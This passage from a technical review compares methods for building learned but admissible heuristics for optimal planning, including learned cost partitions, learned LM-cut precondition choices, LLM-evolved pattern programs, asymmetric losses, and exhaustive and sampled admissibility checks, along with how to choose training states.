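3. Feed these lists to a network that compares the actions within each abstraction and then each action across abstractions. It outputs a score S for every pair.
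4. Turn the scores of each action into shares with a *softmax*, which divides e^S for one abstraction by the sum of e^S over all of them.

If an action's scores are 1.1 and 0, its shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so an action of cost 4 gets costs of 3 and 1. An action's shares sum to one even if the network is untrained, so the heuristic is always admissible. But a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a little of every cost goes to abstractions where it does not improve the estimate.

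Barral and colleagues train one network per domain. They sample states from small tasks by random walks, solve the linear program for each, and train the network to reproduce the optimal shares. This target is stricter than necessary. In the one-action example, every split gives the same estimate, but training still penalises any split other than the one the linear program returned. Barral and colleagues suggest adding the heuristic value itself to the training signal.

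They compared the result with three classical ways to split costs, including two that go through the abstractions in order. *Greedy zero-one* partitioning gives each action's whole cost to the first abstraction it affects. *Saturated* partitioning gives each abstraction only as much of the remaining cost as is needed to keep its estimates, and passes the rest to the next. Each search had a 30-minute limit.

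| Cost partitioning | Solved, all six domains (348 tasks) | Solved, without Logistics and Miconic (135 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 285 | 113 |
| Greedy zero-one | 198 | 101 |
| Optimal in every state | 157 | 74 |
| Learned, two best versions | 137 each | 80 and 79 |

The learned splits are often good. One of the two best versions expanded fewer states than greedy zero-one partitioning on 61 tasks and more on 23. It expanded fewer than saturated partitioning on 53 tasks and more on 35, but fewer than optimal partitioning on only 2 and more on 61. The learned heuristic solves fewer tasks overall because it takes too long to evaluate each state.

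The network takes only 3.42% of the evaluation time to predict the weights, so speeding it up would barely help. The rest goes mostly to extracting features and computing abstract distances, which the program has to redo whenever the costs change. But the saturated baseline also computes a new split in every state, so the slow feature extraction probably explains much of the gap. The learned versions also had a hardware advantage, because the classical methods ran on one processor core while the learned ones had that plus three-eighths of an H100, a powerful graphics processor.

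The graphs also leave out facts that never change, such as each passenger's destination in Miconic, the lift domain. Barral and colleagues think this explains at least part of the poor results in Logistics and Miconic.

Karpas, Katz and Markovitch (2011), in *When Optimal is Just Not Good Enough*, used a method that needs much less computation. Before the search, they sampled states, grouped similar ones into clusters and computed an optimal split for one representative of each cluster. During the search, they evaluated every state with each of these splits and kept the highest value. With one type of abstraction, using five representatives solved 359 tasks, compared with 358 for a single split computed at the start state and 238 for a new optimal split in every state. With another type, dividing costs equally solved 362 tasks and the best version of their method only 319, largely because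 the linear program often took too long to solve even once. In both this study and that of Barral and colleagues, computing an optimal split in every state solved fewer tasks than using classical splits that were faster to compute.

### Learning which precondition to follow

The *landmark-cut heuristic* (LM-cut) depends on a different kind of choice. A *landmark* here is a set of actions, and every plan must include at least one action from the set. If the cheapest action in the set costs 3, every plan costs at least 3. LM-cut finds landmarks one after another and adds up their costs without counting the same cost twice.

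*An Admissible Neuro-Symbolic Landmark Cut Heuristic* (Cunow, Müller and colleagues) describes a general version of the algorithm. This version assumes that a single fact is true at the start, that the goal is a single fact, and that every action has a precondition (a fact that must be true before the action). Any task can be rewritten in this form.

1. Choose one precondition for each action.
2. Draw a graph with a node for each fact. For each action, draw an edge from its chosen precondition to every fact the action makes true.
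3. Mark the *goal zone*, which contains the goal and every fact with a path to it that uses only zero-cost actions. If the start is in the zone, return the total so far. If no path leads from the start to the goal, return infinity.
4. Collect the *cut*. It contains every action with an edge into the goal zone from a fact that the start can reach without passing through the zone.
5. Add the cost of the cheapest action in the cut to the total, subtract the same amount from every action in the cut, and return to step 1.

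Each round reduces the cost of at least one action to zero, so the number of rounds is at most the number of actions.

The result is admissible whatever step 1 chooses. Every plan has a first action that makes a fact in the goal zone true. The chosen precondition of this action was true beforehand, so it lies outside the zone. The graph also has a path to it from the start, because it is either the start fact or the effect of an earlier action, whose chosen precondition was true before that, and so on back to the start. The action is therefore in the cut, which makes the cut a landmark. By the same reasoning, a task has no plan if the graph has no path to the goal, so returning infinity is safe.

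Step 5 never subtracts more from an action's cost than remains. The amounts subtracted from one action over all rounds therefore add up to at most its real cost, which makes LM-cut a form of cost partitioning. Since every plan contains an action from each cut, LM-cut's total cannot exceed the cost of an optimal plan.

The choice of preconditions can still change the value a lot. Suppose there are n actions of cost 1, and each makes its own separate fact true as well as a shared fact z. A final action of cost zero achieves the goal but needs z and all n separate facts, so the true cost is n. If step 1 picks z for the final action, the cut contains all n actions. The algorithm adds 1, every cost falls to zero, and the value is 1. If step 1 instead picks a different one of the n separate facts in each round, each cut contains a single action and the value is n.

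The usual rule picks the precondition with the highest estimated cost under *h-max*, which counts only the costliest precondition of each action. This rule doesn't help here, because h-max gives all n + 1 facts the same value.

Cunow and colleagues prove that deciding whether some sequence of choices reaches a value of at least k is NP-complete, so no known algorithm finds the best choices efficiently on every task. Their proof uses the *independent set* problem, the problem of finding a given number of points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes a precondition of the final action, and each link becomes an action that makes both its endpoints true. Picking a new point adds to the value only if it has no link to a point already picked, since otherwise the action for that link already costs zero.

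They therefore use reinforcement learning to train a graph neural network to choose the preconditions. In each round, the network picks one precondition per action and receives the cost of the resulting cut as its reward, so the total reward equals the heuristic value. Rewarding high estimates is safe here because the algorithm ensures that the heuristic value never exceeds the true cost. An ordinary heuristic trained this way could earn a high reward by outputting huge numbers.

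On the start states of 6,334 tasks in ten domains, the learned choice raised the average heuristic value from 13.74 to 14.53. It gave a higher value than the usual rule in 1,424 states, the same value in 4,613 and a lower one in 297. Most of the gain came from Visitall, a domain about visiting the cells of a grid, where the average rose from 18.86 to 28.56. Transport rose from 6.02 to 7.30, and three other domains gained about 0.4 each. In Childsnack, Ferry and Gripper the two rules always gave the same value. LM-cut probably had no room to improve there, because it already matched its upper limit wherever Cunow and colleagues could compute it. That limit is the cost of the lowest-cost plan if facts, once true, stayed true.

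Cunow and colleagues report no search results, so it is unclear whether the higher values help a search solve more tasks. The learned version took 0.247 seconds per state on average, compared with 0.10 for the usual rule, although part of the difference comes from comparing Python code with an optimised planner. With the learned version, a search could evaluate only about 7,300 states in half an hour. The learned choice does worse on some states, so a user could compute both versions and keep the higher value, but this would take even longer.

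### Evolving programs that choose patterns

Both of these methods call a network in every state. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) does the learning before the search. A language model writes a Python program for each domain. Given a new task, the program lists sets of facts (*patterns*), and the planner builds a pattern database for each one. Saturated cost partitioning then combines the databases, so the heuristic is admissible whatever patterns the program picks.

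The process starts from a simple program that puts each goal fact in a pattern of its own. The language model, Kimi K2.5, also receives the rules of the domain and descriptions of three training tasks. An open-source tool called OpenEvolve then repeats the following loop 100 times:

1. Pick an existing program as the parent.
2. Show the language model the parent and some of the best programs so far, and ask for an improved version.
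3. Run the new program on the training tasks, from the easiest to the hardest, and plan with the patterns it returns. Stop early if it fails on a task.
4. Score the program and store it in a grid whose cells group programs by expansions, search time and coverage. It replaces the program in its cell only if it scores higher.

The tool keeps three such populations and occasionally copies the best programs from one to another, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

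The score of a program is its average over the training tasks. A task counts for

valid × (1 + E + T),

where valid is 0 if the patterns break the size limits and 1 otherwise. E measures expansions on a logarithmic scale, from 0 at a million to 1 at a hundred. T does the same for search time, from 0 at 180 seconds to 1 at one second. A task solved with 10,000 expansions in 13.4 seconds has E = T = 0.5 and scores 2. An unsolved task with valid patterns still scores 1, barely less than a task solved just inside both limits. The score therefore rewards speed on easy tasks more than it rewards solving one more hard task, and Phung and colleagues acknowledge a slight mismatch with coverage.

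Phung and colleagues tested the best program for each domain on 30 new tasks, with three minutes per task. One classical baseline uses every useful pattern of up to three facts. Another keeps only the patterns that can raise the combined estimate. As a control, the researchers replaced every non-goal fact in the evolved patterns with a random one, leaving the pattern sizes unchanged.

| Tasks solved out of 30 | All patterns up to size 3 | Selected patterns | Random control | Evolved |
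|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Childsnack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Floortile | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic | 20 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 16 | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| Transport | 12 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Total (210 tasks) | 75 | 74 | 41 | 61 |

By these numbers, the evolved programs were best or tied for best in five of the seven domains. (The count is four in the paper's introduction and five in its conclusion.) The tie in Rovers is weak evidence, since every method solved two tasks there, and each of the two outright wins is by a single task. The control with random facts is more informative, because the total falls from 61 solved tasks to 41, almost the same as the 40 solved with one-fact patterns. The evolved programs must therefore be picking useful facts as well as a good pattern size.

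Miconic accounts for the whole deficit. Without it, the evolved programs solved 57 tasks and each classical baseline solved 55. Yet evolution raised the training score most on Miconic, by 0.484, so a large gain in this score does not guarantee good coverage. Phung and colleagues think that small patterns already capture how passengers and floors interact, which leaves little for larger patterns to add.

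When the evolved programs do well, it is usually because they are faster. They expanded fewer states than the size-3 baseline on only 15 of 55 tasks, but their total search time was shorter on 54 of 76. On the 40 tasks that every systematic method solved, they used 1,230 patterns in total, compared with 49,157 for the size-3 baseline. The baseline with selected patterns can spend up to 100 of its 180 seconds choosing them, so it might catch up under a longer time limit.

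### Three claims to be first

Barral and colleagues describe their heuristic as the first machine-learned one with guaranteed admissibility. Cunow and colleagues claim theirs is the first provably admissible heuristic that combines a neural network with a symbolic algorithm. Phung and colleagues claim theirs is the first method that learns admissible heuristics for a particular domain by design. None of the three papers cites the other two.

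Barral and colleagues' claim is too broad if "machine-learned" covers any use of learning. Karpas and colleagues had learned admissible cost partitions 15 years earlier, and Domshlak and colleagues' classifier also kept the search optimal. Li's *Learning Admissible Heuristics with Neural Networks* had presented methods that guarantee admissibility for networks used to compress heuristics. Phung and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 genetic algorithm that evolved collections of patterns.

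The 2026 designs train once per domain and reuse the result on new and often larger tasks, whereas Karpas, Domshlak and their colleagues learned afresh for each task, within its time limit. Pereira and colleagues make a narrower claim, that they built the first planner to find optimal plans using heuristics that come from a language model and have machine-checked proofs of admissibility, and none of the earlier work contradicts it.

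### The price in strength and speed

Each procedure limits how much learning can achieve. A learned cost split cannot beat the optimal split of the same abstractions, and Barral and colleagues used only abstractions of one or two variables. In some domains LM-cut already reaches its limit, and no choice of preconditions can raise it further. Evolved patterns have to fit in memory. If a procedure's limit is far below the true cost, more training won't close the gap, and the builder needs better abstractions or a different procedure. Computing the limit on a few small tasks before training is therefore worthwhile.

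An admissible heuristic need not be weak, though. Pereira and colleagues let a language model write any heuristic code whose admissibility it can prove, so the only upper limit on the heuristic's values is the true cost-to-go. Their planner expanded fewer states than Scorpion on 152 of the 211 competition tasks that both solved, and more on 55.

How much the learned part slows the search depends on how often it runs. A network that makes a new choice in every state has to save many expansions to make up for its running time. An evolved program runs once per task and takes negligible time. Saturated cost partitioning with classical patterns is a sensible baseline for a builder who needs optimal plans now, since neither Barral and colleagues nor Phung and colleagues beat it on total coverage.

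### What the user still has to trust

Even when a heuristic is proven never to overestimate, a bug in the code that builds abstractions, computes distances or subtracts costs can make it do so. Even a correctly implemented softmax can produce shares that add up to slightly more than one, because computers round numbers. Rounding the resulting costs down slightly fixes this.

The search must also reopen states, because learned choices can make the heuristic inconsistent. Suppose the network outputs a good split in one state, giving an estimate of 4, and an action of cost 1 leads to a state where it outputs a bad split, giving an estimate of 0. Optimal cost partitioning avoids this because the linear program could reuse the previous state's split, so its value is at least as high as that split would give in the new state. Learned choices for LM-cut can also make the heuristic inconsistent.

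Barral and colleagues checked that their plans cost the same as those of the classical methods on every task both solved. This check is useful but weak, because an overestimate away from the optimal path leaves the plan unchanged. A stronger test is to compare the heuristic with the true cost-to-go of every state in some small tasks. No learned choice can cause an overestimate in these designs, so even one beyond rounding error indicates a bug.

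Pereira and colleagues reduce the amount of code a user must trust by having a proof checker verify the search as well as the heuristic. The user must still trust the checker, the compiler and runtime, the program that reads the task, and the formal definition of the planning language. The verified search is slower. Without heuristic guidance, it took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's on the competition tasks both solved.

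The proofs also require each task to meet certain conditions, such as no block having two blocks directly on top of it. The planner checks these conditions before it searches, and it rejected three of 1,170 test tasks. During development, the checks exposed a mistake in a competition training task, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. An optimal plan for the task as written could have moved a second robot onto that tile.

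## Training a network to underestimate and testing whether it does

A network that outputs the distance directly avoids the limits of a surrounding procedure, but nothing in its construction prevents it from overestimating. Its builder can train it to favor underestimates and then measure how often it still overestimates.

Ernandes and Gori, who trained such networks for the 15-puzzle in 2004, called the result *likely-admissible*, meaning that the estimate in a state is admissible with some probability α. Marom and Rosman explain that only overestimates on the optimal plan matter, so if errors in different states are independent, A* returns an optimal plan of n steps with probability at least αⁿ. For α = 0.95 and 53 steps, this lower bound is about 7%.

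This limit is very pessimistic. With α set to 0.95, Marom and Rosman's heuristic led to optimal plans on 67.8% of 100 standard 15-puzzle positions, whose optimal plans average 53 moves. One likely reason is that overestimates tend to occur together, so many plans contain none. Small overestimates are also harmless in this puzzle. The plans from a given position all have even lengths or all have odd lengths, so a suboptimal plan is at least two moves longer than an optimal one. By the excess-cost bound, an overestimate below 2 therefore cannot change the cost of the plan.

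### Why ordinary training overestimates

Most networks learn by minimising the squared error (h − h*)². Suppose a network gives the same output for ten states, five of them 6 steps from the goal and five 8 steps away. The output with the lowest squared error is the average, 7, which overestimates the distance for half of the states. A larger network could separate more of these groups, but a heuristic network is usually far smaller than a table of all the distances, so it has to give some different states the same output.

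Samadi, Siabani and colleagues, in *Compressing Pattern Databases with Learning*, attribute overestimation to squared error, which penalises an estimate one step too high as much as an estimate one step too low. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, found that a network trained with squared error on the 8-puzzle overestimated in 34% of test states.

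### Making overestimates cost more

An *asymmetric loss* multiplies the penalty when the estimate is too high. Sahay multiplies the squared error by 100 in that case. For the group of ten states, the best output h then minimises 100(h − 6)² + (8 − h)², which gives h ≈ 6.02. This is still slightly too high for half the group, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. A larger factor shrinks the excess but never removes it. If every action costs one, rounding the output down removes any excess below 1, because true distances are whole numbers.

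If the penalty is proportional to the error rather than to its square, the best output for the group with the same factor of 100 is exactly 6. It would rise to 8 only if fewer than one in 101 of the states were at distance 6, and those states would then get an overestimate of 2. The squared penalty therefore tends to leave many tiny overestimates, while the proportional penalty tends to leave a few large ones. Samadi and colleagues used an asymmetric error that produced a quarter as many overestimates as ordinary squared error.

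Sahay also lowers the training targets. Each state's target is the lowest sum of step cost and estimated distance among its neighbours, minus 0.1. These reductions add up along a path, so a state ten steps from the goal gets a target of about 9, unless a simple admissible estimate is higher. On the 8-puzzle, lowered targets alone left overestimates in 8.2% of states, and adding the asymmetric loss reduced this to 2.0%. Sahay proves that the targets never exceed the true distance if the process starts from an admissible heuristic and applies each update exactly. The proof does not cover the program, which starts from a network with random weights and only approximates each update.

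Marom and Rosman instead have the network output a spread σ as well as an average. The heuristic is a value that the true distance should reach or exceed with probability α. For α = 0.95 this is the average minus 1.64σ, so an average of 50 with a spread of 2 gives an estimate of 46.7. Their results on the 15-puzzle show what caution costs:

| Setting | States generated per task | Plans that are optimal | Average excess cost |
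|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95 | 78.8 million | 67.8% | 2.2% |
| α = 0.75 | 9.4 million | 59.0% | 3.0% |
| α = 0.5 | 5.3 million | 52.3% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary network, average only | 3.1 million | 10.9% | 10.8% |

At α = 0.5 the heuristic is the average, as it is for the ordinary network, but it leads to an optimal plan almost five times as often. Most of that gain must come from training. Both networks learned from plans they had found themselves, and lower estimates during training produced shorter plans to learn from.

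The value of α is a setting, not a measured probability. At α = 0.95, the same method gave optimal plans on 28.8% of 24-puzzles and 99.6% of 15-block stacking tasks. Marom and Rosman point out that α would be a true probability only if the network had learned from optimal plans.

### A loss for whole-number distances

When every action costs one, a network can treat each possible distance k as a class and give it a probability p_k. The heuristic is then the most probable distance. The usual loss for such a network is *cross-entropy*, −log p_{h*}, which depends only on the probability of the correct distance. Futuhi and Sturtevant replace it with *cross-entropy admissibility* (CEA):

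L = −log [ Σ (k/h*)^β · p_k ] − η · log p_{h*}, where k runs from 1 to h*.

The sum counts probability on the correct distance and on lower ones, but not on higher ones. The weight (k/h*)^β is 1 at the correct distance and falls as k decreases. The penalty for low estimates is almost zero when β is small and becomes large as β grows. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by a small number η, and it raises the estimate towards the correct value. The formula does not work for a true distance of 0, so a builder has to handle that case separately.

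Suppose the true distance is 4, β = 1 and η = 0.01, and the network gives probability 0.6 to the correct distance and 0.4 to a wrong one. If the wrong distance is 3, the sum is 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9 and the loss is 0.105 + 0.005 = 0.11. If the wrong distance is 5, the sum is 0.6 and the loss is 0.511 + 0.005 ≈ 0.52. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases.

The loss discourages overestimates but does not rule them out. For example, the network may be unable to distinguish some states at distance 4 from others at distance 5. If we ignore the small second term and set β = 1, the best output for the group is 4 when more than 10% of the states are at distance 4. When fewer are, the best output is 5, which is an overestimate for the states at distance 4. Lowering β to 0.1 moves the threshold to about 1%, whereas under ordinary cross-entropy it is 50%. Futuhi and Sturtevant recommend starting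 with β = 1 and η = 0.1 and reducing both whenever the loss and the number of overestimates stop falling.

### Results on the Rubik's Cube

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for the cube's eight corner pieces and for six or seven of its twelve edge pieces. A fourth network learned only the difference between the six-edge table and a smaller four-edge table, and the heuristic adds its output to the four-edge value. They tried this because more than 86% of the six-edge entries are 7 or 8, and a network that outputs these common values too often will overestimate the distance from states closer to the goal.

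They compared CEA with ordinary cross-entropy and with compressed tables of about the same size. A compressed table stores only the lowest value of each group of entries, so it never overestimates. The entry counts below are the published rates multiplied by the size of each table.

| Table | Method | Average value | Share too high | Entries too high | Size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners: 88,179,840 entries, average 8.76 | CEA | 8.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 26 | 1.89 |
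| | Cross-entropy | 8.76 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 176,000 | 1.89 |
| | Compressed table | 6.84 | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |
| 7 edges: 510,935,040 entries, average 8.51 | CEA | 7.45 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,200 | 3.75 |
| | Cross-entropy | 8.44 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 7.2 million | 3.75 |
| | Compressed table | 6.83 | 0 | 0 | 3.65 |
| 6 edges: 42,577,920 entries, average 7.65 | CEA | 6.92 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,800 | 1.95 |
| | Cross-entropy | 7.46 | 9 × 10⁻² | 3.8 million | 1.95 |
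| | Compressed table | 6.68 | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Difference, 6 edges minus 4: 42,577,920 entries, average 1.90 | CEA | 1.31 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 130 | 3.20 |
| | Cross-entropy | 1.89 | 0.15 | 6.4 million | 3.20 |
| | Compressed table | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.04 |

CEA gives a higher average than the compressed table in all four cases. With the corner network, a search generated fewer than half as many states as with the compressed table. The corner network also matches the full table's average, so training it to underestimate does not lower the average there. On seven edges, it lowers the average by about one move, from 8.44 with ordinary cross-entropy to 7.45 with CEA. Learning the difference looks better than learning the six-edge table directly. Based on the published distributions, the combined estimate averages about 7.06 instead of 6.92 and is too high for about a thirtieth as many entries, although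 the network is larger.

The exact overestimation rates are uncertain because the published rates don't match the paper's charts. The counts in the charts add up to 202 overestimated entries for the corner network and 13,980 for the seven-edge network. For the seven-edge network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, they add up to about 76 million, or 15% of the table, but the published rate is 1.4%. The paper calls the corner network fully admissible, which is wrong by both the published rate and the chart count. The rate "below 10⁻⁶" in the paper's conclusion fits the corner network at most.

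Making the network smaller eventually brings the overestimates back. On the corners, a 0.86 MB network overestimated at the same rate as the 1.89 MB one. The rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 0.51 MB and to 10⁻³, or about 88,000 entries, at 0.24 MB.

A network can overestimate a table entry without overestimating the real cube's distance from solved. Each seven-edge entry stands for about 85 billion cube positions, and its value is a lower bound on the distance of all of them. If the table value is 7 and the network outputs 9 for a position that is 15 moves from solved, the estimate is still admissible. But for every entry, at least one position is exactly as far from solved as the table value, so each overestimated entry makes the heuristic inadmissible somewhere. (Playing a shortest abstract solution backwards from the solved cube produces such a position.) Random cubes are usually 17 or 18 moves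 from solved, well above any value in these tables, so the harm is concentrated in the positions near the goal that every plan ends with.

### Checking every entry and repairing the exceptions

A network that reads only the abstracted state has at most as many different inputs as the table has entries. Every real cube position maps to one of those entries, so checking them all shows whether the network ever overestimates. The searches in *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) evaluated about 116,000 states per second on one graphics card. At that speed, checking 519 million entries takes about 75 minutes, while checking all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ cube positions would take about 12 million years.

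Once the builder knows which entries are too high, the simplest repair is to store their correct values in a separate table that the search checks before using the network. Samadi and colleagues did this in 2008. For two pattern databases of the 15-puzzle, using one network per database left 8% of the entries to store. Dividing the entries into groups, each with its own network, reduced this to 2%. The complete system used 0.5 MB instead of 11 MB, but the search generated 15% more states.

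The same repair would suit the networks of Futuhi and Sturtevant, which leave far fewer exceptions. At five bytes each, the 13,980 wrong seven-edge entries would add about 70 kilobytes to a 3.75 MB network. The corrected estimates would never exceed the table's values, and so would never exceed the true distances.

Li and colleagues remove the overestimates without a list. Their network also gives a probability to each distance. The program adds up these probabilities from the lowest distance upwards, and the heuristic is the distance at which the total reaches a cutoff q, rather than the most probable distance. The program lowers q until no entry is too high. This always succeeds, because q = 0 returns zero everywhere, but a single bad state can weaken the heuristic for all the others. In one example, a state's correct value is 1 but the network gives 2 a probability of 0.99, so q must fall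 to 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ before the program returns 1. Another state, whose correct value is 9, then gets 7.

Their second method takes the lower output of two networks. The second network trains on the states that the first overestimated, together with many randomly chosen states that the first did not overestimate. These extra states are labelled with the highest possible value so that the second network does not lower their estimates. Adding more networks cannot create a new overestimate, and two were enough even for a table of 519 million entries. On one such table for the 15-puzzle, a combination of both methods added 2.51 moves on average to a simple admissible estimate, while a slightly smaller compressed table added 1.65 and the full table added 3.97. But in TopSpin, a puzzle about sorting numbered tokens on a ring, a compressed table beat all the networks when both were a hundredth of the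 full table's size.

Cutoffs as small as 10⁻¹⁸ are safe only if the network runs exactly the same way in the search as in the check, because a different graphics card, batch size or number format can change the rounding. Futuhi and Sturtevant train with 32-bit numbers but search with 16-bit numbers, so they were right to measure the 16-bit version.

Many planning networks take the complete state as input and accept tasks of any size. An exhaustive check of such a network covers only the tasks whose states have all been enumerated, so the network may pass the check on every small task and still overestimate on a larger one.

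### What a sample can show

When the builder cannot check every state, they have to sample. If the true rate of overestimates is p, then n independently sampled states contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% at p ≈ 3/n, so finding no overestimates in n states gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. The limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 states, and lowering it to 2 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 150,000 states with no overestimates.

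Even at that rate, a search that evaluates 100,000 states has about an 86% chance of encountering at least one overestimate, assuming errors are independent (1 − (1 − 0.00002)^100,000 ≈ 0.86).

The independence assumption fails in real searches because they evaluate neighbouring states, which give the network similar inputs and so tend to produce similar errors. At this rate, a search over 100,000 states contains two overestimates on average. If overestimates always come in groups of 100, only about one search in 50 contains any, but that search contains 100.

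A search also doesn't visit states in the proportions of a random sample. A* tends to expand states with low estimates first, so it leaves many overestimated states on the open list. It also has to pass through states close to the goal, and a random sample contains almost none of these. Only 33,181 of the 511 million seven-edge entries are within four moves of the goal, so 10,000 entries drawn at random would include fewer than one of them on average. It is better to sample each distance separately, include all the states near the goal, and add states from real searches.

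If the user mainly cares about whether plans are optimal, whole tasks are a better statistical unit than states, because independently drawn tasks give independent results even when errors cluster within a task. If the search returns an optimal plan on all 300 randomly drawn tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of suboptimal plans is about 1%. This test needs an optimal solver for comparison, and its result applies only to tasks drawn in the same way.

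Sahay's results on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a cell toggles it and its neighbours, suggest that testing on a sample of states can miss overestimates. For the network trained with squared error on the 3 × 3 version, the table of test results shows no overestimates, but an exhaustive check of all 512 states found 69 (13.48%). Sahay does not explain the difference. Random presses often cancel out and rarely lead to the states furthest from the goal, so the sample may have missed many of the states that the network overestimates. The exhaustive check found no overestimates for the network trained with the asymmetric loss, which is much stronger evidence than the sample provides.

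### A safety offset that can be too small

For any state, a known plan gives an upper limit on the true distance to the goal, and an admissible heuristic gives a lower limit. An estimate above the upper limit is too high, and an estimate at or below the lower limit is not. An estimate between the two may or may not be too high.

Sahay's *calibration offset* uses the wrong one of these limits. After training, the program scrambles the puzzle by d random moves, for d from 1 to 10, and records how far each estimate exceeds d. It then subtracts the largest excess, δ, from every estimate. But d is only an upper limit on the true distance, because later moves in a scramble may undo earlier ones.

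Suppose a scramble of 10 moves leaves the puzzle 6 moves from the goal, and the network estimates 9. The estimate is below 10, so this state contributes nothing to δ. If no other state's estimate exceeds its scramble depth, the offset is 0 and the overestimate of 3 remains. Sahay calls the offset conservative because the true distance can be less than d, but the offset can be too small for the same reason.

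Such scrambles are common. In the 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube with 18 possible moves, three per face, a random move has a 1/6 chance of turning the same face as the move before. The two moves then merge into one or cancel. If the program draws each move independently, about 81% of ten-move scrambles contain at least one such pair.

The test of the 2 × 2 cube has the same weakness. Sahay compares each estimate with the length of the plan that the calibrated network found, or with the scramble depth for the 42% of tasks where it found no plan. Neither comparison can show that an estimate is admissible. Sahay counts about 3.7 million states for this cube, so a breadth-first search from the goal could have found every true distance. The calibrated and uncalibrated networks also expanded exactly the same average number of states on the cube and on Lights Out, which suggests that the offset was zero for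 both puzzles.

The 8-puzzle results use true distances, but the scrambles have at most ten moves, while the hardest positions need 31. The claimed savings are also uncertain because the abstract reports 83.0% fewer expansions on the cube and 1.9% fewer on the 8-puzzle, while the results give 71.1% and 21.1%.

The offset prevents overestimates on the sampled states if the program measures the excess over the true distance or over a lower bound on it. In the example, a pattern database that gives 5 would make the offset at least 4 and the final estimate at most 5, below the true distance of 6. Estimates for new states can still exceed the true distance. If the offset is based on 10,000 independent states, the 95% upper limit on the share of new states with overestimates is again about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The correction also weakens the heuristic because it lowers every estimate by the excess found in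 the worst sampled state. An offset of 4 reduces all estimates of 4 or less to zero.

### What a proof can cover

An exhaustive check proves that a heuristic is admissible on the states it covers, provided the search runs the same computation. Li and colleagues proved admissibility this way for networks on abstractions of up to 519 million states. The networks that Futuhi and Sturtevant trained with CEA failed similar checks, the worst of them on 10,000 to 14,000 entries. None of these papers proves anything about a network's estimates for states that were not evaluated.

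Proving admissibility without listing the states would require reasoning about the network's weights. Consistency is a more promising property to prove because it does not involve the true distance, and it implies admissibility if the estimate is zero at every goal. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) trains a graph network to encourage consistent heuristics for planning, but the guarantee requires consistency to hold for every action in every state.

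Most of these networks consist of units that either pass on their input or return zero. For any given combination of units that return zero, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can check the consistency inequality. But Sahay's network has 640 such units, and the inequality involves two copies of it, one for each state, so there are up to 2¹²⁸⁰ combinations to check. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once by bounding each unit's output, but the general problem is NP-complete.

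Verifying a policy means proving something about a whole run, for example that following the policy from any state leads to a goal. This is easy to check if the states can be listed. A policy that always takes its most likely action gives each state a single successor, so a program can compute all the successors once and then trace which states end at a goal and which end in a loop. This takes one network evaluation per state, as does checking a heuristic.

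If the guarantee must cover tasks of every size, a short program is much easier to verify than a network. The proofs of Pereira and colleagues apply to all tasks that meet their conditions, and are about the compiled function that A* evaluates, not a simplified model. Their project also has a quicker test that needs no true distances and would work for a network too. It goes through reachable states, checks that the heuristic is consistent and zero at goals, and reports any transition that violates consistency.

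## Choosing training states and cost labels

Every loss in the previous section compares the network's estimate for a state with a known cost, called the state's *label*. A training set for a heuristic is a list of states with their labels. Its builder has to decide which states to include and where to get the labels. One decision limits the other, because most ways of finding states also produce a particular kind of label.

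### Where the states come from

| Source of states | Label that comes with them | States it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans | Exact | States just off the plan, dead ends |
| Breadth-first search backwards from the goal | Exact or slightly too high | States far from the goal, dead ends |
| Depth-first search backwards from the goal | Often far too high | States near the goal, dead ends |
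| Random walks backwards from the goal | Too high if the walk doubles back | States that few random walks reach, dead ends |
| Random walks forwards from a start | None | States near the goal |
| The search that will use the heuristic | Plan cost, if it finds a plan | States that the current heuristic rates badly |

An optimal plan gives the exact cost to the goal from every state on it, without further search. If the plan has 50 steps of cost one, the state after 20 steps is 30 steps from the goal. Gupta and Li (2024), in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*, use only such states, because labelling any other state would take another search. But a search must also evaluate many states that are not on the plan, and this training set contains none of them.

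States near the goal deserve extra weight in training. Gupta and Li gave A* the true distances in a set of mazes, then added random errors to all but one third of the search. They measured efficiency by comparing the number of expansions with that of A* using a simple admissible estimate. With a typical error of 4, the noisy search was on average 1.54 times as efficient when the third nearest the goal was correct, but only 1.08 times as efficient when the third nearest the start was correct.

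Training only on states near the goal works badly, however. In Sokoban, a model trained on the last third of each plan made A* 3.0 times as efficient, while one trained on the same number of states from whole plans made it 8.4 times as efficient. The best mixture made A* 10.2 times as efficient. It drew states from whole plans but favoured those near the goal, picking a state at distance d with probability proportional to 1/d^1.25.

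A backward search never generates a dead end, because every state it generates has a path to the goal. In Spanner, this means the training data never includes a state where the worker has left too many spanners behind. Planning goals are also usually incomplete. The goal "block A is on block B" doesn't specify where the other blocks are, so a backward search generates incomplete states and the program has to fill in the missing facts. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (Bettker, Minini and colleagues, 2022) found that filling them in at random often produces impossible states. In the 8-puzzle, only 8% of the filled-in states were reachable from the start. When the program followed rules about which facts can't be true together, all the states were reachable, and search with the trained heuristic needed 64 expansions instead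 of 155.

### Good coverage can matter more than exact labels

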